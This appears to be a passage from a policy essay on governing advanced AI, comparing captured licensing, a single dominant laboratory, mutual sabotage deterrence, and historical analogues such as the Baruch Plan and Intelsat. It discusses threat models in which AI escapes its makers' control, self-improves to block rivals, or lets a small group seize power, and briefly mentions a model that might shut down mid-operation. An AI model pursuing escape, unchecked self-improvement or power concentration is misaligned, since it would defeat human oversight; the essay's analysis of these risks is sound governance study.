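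Officials could also destroy the licensing system by using it for political ends. If they refused to license models from companies they disliked, those companies would gain more from changing the government than from improving their safeguards. The system would be more likely to last if the tests were published, companies had a right to appeal, and the regulator's budget did not depend on them. Khan also questions the need for private assessors, since a government team could examine the models of about five leading developers without depending on them for fees.

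A licence to train would face the same pressures as a pause, since a refusal leaves a company with idle chips and nothing to sell. Such a licence would probably need the chip tracking and international agreement that MIRI's treaty requires.

### After a licence

Governments could copy the ports and make a common safety test a condition of selling AI in their markets. A company would gain nothing by moving its headquarters, because it would need the same approval to reach customers in Europe or the United States. Established companies would accept this more readily than a national licence, since their foreign competitors would have to pass the same test. The arrangement would be fairly stable if the largest markets recognised one another's tests. It would not stop companies from using dangerous models internally, and it would do little to control models whose weights have been published.

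Insurance and audits could replace some of the regulator's work. If a government made developers liable for severe harm and required them to insure against it, insurers would demand tests before covering a model. But no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. The United States faced a milder version of this problem with nuclear power in 1957, when Congress capped plant operators' liability so that they could get insurance. Audits can also fail, as they did with the *Erika*, a tanker that broke up off Brittany in 1999. Shipowners pay private societies to certify their ships, and French courts later convicted the society that had approved the *Erika*, along with the ship's owner. AI companies will choose their own auditors under the White House Accord, so they could favour lenient ones unless the government assigned auditors or made companies change them regularly.

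A captured licence is more likely than either if the White House turns the Accord into law on the six signatories' preferred terms. The companies would gain protection from newcomers, and officials would gain a legal basis for the influence over AI that they exercised informally in June. Neither group would have much reason to change the arrangement, and customers would barely notice what it cost them.

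The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new major airlines out for about forty years. It lost its power after 1978, partly because airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside its control and charged much less, so Congress could see that fares elsewhere were higher than they needed to be. Open-weight models could allow the same comparison with licensed AI, so companies that had captured the licensing system would have good reason to ask the government to ban those models.

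## One dominant laboratory, whether private, national or international

Under licensing, several developers still compete to build the best model that officials will approve. Some proposals would end this competition by leaving the most advanced work to one laboratory. Their main argument is that a laboratory with no rivals could stop for a year to fix a problem found in testing, without losing its position to a less careful developer. Governments would also have only one developer to guard and inspect.

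The monopoly could be a company that had pulled far ahead, a national project that merged or took over existing companies, or an international body with exclusive rights. A private monopoly would need no treaty or new law. A national project could have military security and answer to elected officials. An international body could share control and profits with countries that would otherwise fear being left behind. But in each case, everyone outside the laboratory would have to trust the people who controlled it, and powerful outsiders might try to stop it instead.

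### A company that pulls ahead

No company was close to a monopoly in late 2026. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the Epoch Capabilities Index in November. The lead had recently moved between the two companies. OpenAI's previous model led Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 overall but trailed it by three points on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress.

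Google was not far behind. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, which brought the company closer to the frontier than it had been since February. Fable 5.2 then raised the record to 174, about seven months ahead of Argon at the usual rate of progress. But Google soon had a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, which *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) called an impressive improvement, though still overrated. Their own test of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, despite its poor results in software engineering. *The Epoch Brief* adds that the best open-weight model was six or seven months behind on cybersecurity.

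These scores cover only released models, so one company could have a larger lead internally. It could extend that lead if its AI sped up its research, and it could keep its best model private so nobody could distil it. But its rivals can buy the same chips and hire away its staff. Nvidia would also rather sell to several competing laboratories than to one that could dictate prices.

Rivals could also give up voluntarily. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to start helping it. OpenAI was then a small non-profit. A company with investors to repay would find such a promise much harder to keep, and its managers would have to agree that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy.

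### What Washington would do about a private monopoly

A private monopoly's most powerful opponent might be its own government. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 gives some idea of how such a conflict would begin. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company on 24 February until that Friday to give way. Otherwise the Pentagon would either label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it adapt its model to military needs.

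Hegseth applied the label under two different laws and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Trump banned the company's products throughout the government. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the designations and blocked both bans. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she found unlawful retaliation against a critic, partly because the Pentagon had kept trying to work with the company it called dangerous.

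A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. By 20 November the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

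The Pentagon could threaten to cut Anthropic off because it could buy from other companies. It could not make that threat to a monopolist whose models were far better than anyone else's, so it would have to compel the company or take control of it. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the act clearly lets officials put their orders ahead of other customers', but it is less clear that they can make a company build a version of its product that it refuses to sell.

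Public ownership has supporters on the left and the right. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Trump said in June the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, an idea close to one from Senator Sanders. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning both companies into public agencies, with product development run much like a national laboratory. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* expects the decision in the United States or China to depend on leaders' fears and on sudden advances in AI. A company that made such an advance would therefore make a government takeover more likely just as it gained its monopoly.

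### A national project and the Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop human-level AI. Such a project would stop American companies racing one another and might keep secrets better than they do. Its supporters also argue that if superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest, the United States must not let China build it first.

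Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that premise and argue that it makes racing extremely dangerous. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and that governments know this. China and Russia would then see an American project as a threat to their survival. They would keep pace if their spies could steal its results, so the project would gain little, and they would have more reason to attack it if their spies failed.

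Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this dilemma and think none would work. If its rivals did not realise how important the technology was, they would not be racing, and the United States would not need to beat them. Keeping the project secret would be difficult because its power use, supply chains and staff would be hard to hide. If the rivals held back because they expected to win, the race would be so close that nobody could risk slowing down for safety.

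They also argue that winning could be disastrous. For one country to gain a decisive lead, its AI would probably have to improve suddenly, because rivals could copy or interrupt slower progress. Sudden improvement would leave researchers little time to find out whether they could control the system. Even if they could, the few people running the project would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign countries, which would make a coup much easier.

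Whether to race therefore depends on what each country expects the other to do. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *r* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*r*, while racing is worth 2*r* + (1 − *r*). Holding back is better if

10*r* > *r* + 1,

or when *r* is more than 1/9, so even slight trust is enough. This depends heavily on the assumption that a lone winner gets only 2. If a government expected 9.5 from winning alone, it would need to be at least 67 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. If it expected more than 10, it would race even against a rival it trusted completely.

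Another of their examples shows why good intentions may not be enough. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the US government considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build one. To change that decision, verification would have to reduce the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent.

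The weakest step in Katzke and Futerman's argument is the claim that rivals would attack. Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites in countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. An attack on American data centres would be far more dangerous for the attacker. Katzke and Futerman reply that a government might prefer a limited attack, perhaps by hackers, to permanent inferiority. They cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly resorted to military force. This is weak evidence, because players in a war game do not risk their own cities, but it is enough to make a peaceful reaction uncertain.

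### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, who formerly ran Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They expect rivals to disable any project that seems likely to win dominance or escape its makers' control. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every government expects such attacks, none will pay for a project that its rivals will disable.

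A rival could begin by spying, then corrupt training data or make chips fail in ways that looked accidental. If that did not work, it could openly attack power and cooling systems, first by hacking and eventually with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect itself by moving its data centres underground. Construction would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and hackers and disloyal employees would still be able to get in.

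They want governments to agree on what each step means, build large data centres far from cities and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They also suggest that governments promise not to fortify data centres, much as the 1972 treaty limited missile defences so that neither superpower could feel safe striking first.

Rivals' threat to stop a project has to be fairly reliable to deter a government. As before, let mutual restraint be worth 1 to the government. Suppose that winning is worth 2, with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that a wrecked project leaves the government with 0.5. If rivals stop the project with probability *s*, the project is worth 1.8(1 − *s*) + 0.5*s*, which is less than 1 only when *s* is above about 62 per cent. Rivals with an 80 per cent chance of noticing the project in time and a 70 per cent chance of then stopping it would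 succeed 56 per cent of the time, so the government would go ahead. A 90 per cent chance of noticing would raise their success rate to 63 per cent, just enough to deter it.

### Red lines, hidden projects and escalation

It is unclear what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully autonomous AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors. They distinguish this from research in which AI assists people, but companies are moving gradually from one to the other. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration suggests that AI already has a large effect, yet no government has publicly threatened to attack because of it. If each step seems too small to justify an attack, a project could get very far before anyone acted.

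Rivals also need to be able to track a project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers mutual threats of sabotage a possible default, but argues that this would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and disrupt it. Satellites can find a large new data centre, but they cannot show that researchers in an old one have discovered a much better training method or copied a finished model elsewhere. The leader could also hide its best results from customers, and so from foreign spies posing as customers.

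The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over a race but warns that AI could improve surveillance and computer security so much that covert sabotage stopped working. Rivals could then threaten only military strikes, which would make crises much more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Taiwan's chip factories would be an obvious target for a country trying to stop a rival's project, and leaders might not know whether an attack was aimed only at the AI project.

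Sabotage has delayed weapons programmes without such a war, including those of Nazi Germany and Iran. But Germany was already fighting its attackers, and Iran was much weaker than the United States. Sabotage between two nuclear powers would be a less familiar risk, so deterrence might work for years, keeping both from trying for dominance, and still end very badly.

### The American nuclear monopoly

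Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but that did not stop even Britain, its closest ally, from wanting its own. British scientists had helped build the bomb, and Britain expected to share the results. In August 1946, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which put the technology under a civilian commission and cut off nearly all cooperation with other countries, including Britain.

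In January 1947, a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. Britain tested it off Australia in October 1952. Ministers had wanted a bomb partly to preserve Britain's standing as a great power, so they might have built one even without the American law. But by excluding Britain, the law removed the main alternative, a shared project. In 1958, after Britain had also tested hydrogen bombs, the United States resumed close cooperation.

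The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly in four years. It had spies inside the Manhattan Project, and its first bomb closely followed an American design. American intelligence had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet test, but it took place in August 1949. The United States had not used its monopoly to force the Soviet Union to stop developing a bomb. In 1947 it had only about a dozen bombs, too few to be sure of winning a war. Some people did suggest war. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes.

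By the definition used here, the four-year nuclear monopoly undermined itself, because the bomb made rival states far more determined to have one. But a monopoly on superintelligence might be harder to break, because an AI, unlike a bomb, could improve its successor and might also find and disable rival projects. Four years would then be plenty of time to make the lead permanent.

### Baruch's plan and MAGIC

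In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to give an international authority control of all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to reactors. The State Department report behind the plan recommended spreading the plants among several countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would still have theirs.

Under the Baruch Plan, no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and inspections discussed later. The Soviet sequence would have left the Soviet Union free to build a bomb in secret, while the American one would have kept the Soviet Union from having a bomb as inspectors searched its territory. The UN's atomic commission approved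 the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a similar body for AI. Its members would stop all training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in Miotti's draft treaty, everywhere except at the consortium. Cloud companies would enforce the limit, and members would control the supply of chips. The consortium would begin with systems about as capable as GPT-4 and build more capable ones only after proving that they would be safe. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medicines.

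The consortium could operate from a single site in a neutral country, such as Singapore, or from fewer than ten linked laboratories. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that one organisation might make slower progress on safety than many competing groups. They also see a conflict between admitting all countries and protecting secrets, so they suggest letting many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced research.

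The Manhattan Project, which is cited as evidence that a huge project can stay secret, had 130,000 workers at its peak and was kept secret from the public but not from Soviet spies. Secrecy would be even harder for MAGIC, because its staff would come from rival countries whose governments would want them to bring home what they learned.

The laboratory's success would add to that temptation. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model could also make the largest models much more dangerous. Each discovery would therefore make theft more valuable and let a secret project do more with its chips. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to the plan, the point on which the Baruch Plan failed. The difference is that neither the United States nor China has superintelligence yet, so neither would have to give it up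 while the other kept its options open.

### Intelsat and its rivals

Governments once created a shared body with an exclusive position in a valuable technology. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat, the consortium that the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted to win influence in developing countries and beat the Soviet Union to a visible success in space. European governments considered building a rival system but found that they lacked the technology.

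Votes in Intelsat depended on use. The United States began with 60.1 per cent, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. But important decisions also needed the backing of other members with 12.5 per cent of the votes, so the Americans could not make them without European support. For some of these decisions, this fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days of deadlock. Members received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technology. By 1969 Intelsat covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

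The United States had obtained these terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the US vote at 40 per cent and let members set up separate systems under certain conditions. Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s and from regional ones in the 1980s. Undersea fibre-optic cables took much of its telephone business in the 1990s, and its members privatised it in 2001.

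Attempts to protect Intelsat's position helped create some of this competition. In the early 1970s the United States agreed to launch the two French-German Symphonie satellites only if their owners did not use them commercially. This helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979 and later won a large share of the world's commercial launches. Intelsat also gave its members technical knowledge, although many would eventually have become competitors without it.

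Forethought counts Intelsat as a success because it met its aims and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade. It claims only that a multinational AI project can work and leave both the leader and its allies better off than if the leader acted alone, not that such a project is the best approach. Forethought's more ambitious *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly, in law or in practice, while making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

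Intelsat's later decline is not a decisive objection, because a decade might be enough for an AI project. The Soviet Union's absence from Intelsat is a more serious objection. The Soviet Union launched its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small and did Intelsat little harm. An AI consortium of the United States and its allies would leave out China, whose rival project would be sizable.

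### Who would lose and how they could escape

| Monopoly | Who loses most | Best escape route | How the pressure changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Rival developers, and a government that depends on the company | The government takes control | Grows as the government becomes more dependent |
| National | Rival powers and excluded allies | Spying, sabotage or a project of their own | Grows until the project succeeds or fails |
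| International | The leading companies, and powers that gave up their own projects | Leaving with trained staff, or working in secret | Grows as members learn the methods |

A company that beat its commercial rivals could still lose its lead, because government officials can withhold the electricity, imported chips and legal protection it needs. It could respond by making itself useful to them, as Anthropic did when it promised officials early access to its models in June. If enough officials relied on it, the company might capture its regulator instead of losing its independence. It would then hold a government-backed monopoly, which would look to China much like a national project.

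A national project would face pressure from abroad almost immediately. Some of its opponents would have been rivals in any case, but each advance would give them more reason to act before it was too late. This makes a national laboratory the most clearly self-undermining of the three kinds, unless the advances come too quickly for anyone to react. Excluding allies would probably also be a mistake, judging by the 1946 law that cut Britain off from American nuclear research. Allies that supply the project's chips and chip-making equipment would have more influence than Britain had then.

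An international monopoly would start with the fewest opponents because it could compensate companies and give smaller states access to research they could not otherwise afford. But the United States and China would each have to believe that the other could not seize the laboratory or use its own scientists to restart a national project. Spreading the work over several countries would make a seizure less useful, but it would also leave each host with part of what it needed to continue alone.

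### What could replace a monopoly

If a national bid for dominance failed, the most likely outcome would be a small group of rivals under mutual threat. This arrangement would need no treaty, and no member would gain by trying for dominance as long as the others could detect and stop the attempt. Members could still compete up to the point that would provoke an attack, so the arrangement would limit the final step to dominance more than the race towards it. It would be fairly stable between two powers with good intelligence about each other, but less stable with more members, because any one of them could misread a project and start a conflict.

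A private monopoly would probably come under state control. Few people inside the country could reverse this once the agencies in charge had come to rely on the laboratory, although courts might limit how they used it. State control would solve nothing abroad, because foreign rivals would respond with national projects of their own, leading again to mutual threats.

Shared ownership could make an attack less attractive. Suppose investors in rival countries owned a fifth of a company that earned $500 billion a year. They would lose $100 billion a year if their governments wrecked the company. But the host government could seize their shares, and dividends would not make up for military defeat. Foreign owners would therefore also need votes, as Intelsat's members had, on what the laboratory built, and chips or copies of the model outside the host's control. Such an arrangement would suit allies.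 China would probably join only if it also had a veto, which American leaders would be reluctant to give while they were ahead.

### When a monopoly would hold

A monopoly would hold against its opponents if its lead grew faster than they could react. Suppose that rivals notice the danger when a laboratory is *v* months ahead, and that a lead of *d* months would let it block any response. If the lead doubles every *T* months, the time between these two points is

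*T* × log₂(*d*/*v*).

With *v* = 6 and *d* = 24, the lead must double twice. Rivals have two years to spy, negotiate, build their own systems or prepare an attack if the lead doubles once a year, but only four months if it doubles every two months, which is too short for a government that needs six months to agree on a response.

There is no known evidence in late 2026 that any company's lead is growing like this, since the top two are tied and a third is close behind. A lead could start growing this way if one laboratory automated its research well before the others and kept the resulting models to itself. Secrecy would help by delaying rivals from noticing, and a monopoly on chips would help by slowing their response.

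However, the same speed would remove the main reason for wanting a monopoly. A laboratory whose lead doubled every two months would have to make its most dangerous improvements within a few months, with each new system building the next, before it was safe from interference. It could slow down and test its models carefully only afterwards, because slowing down earlier would give its rivals time to respond.
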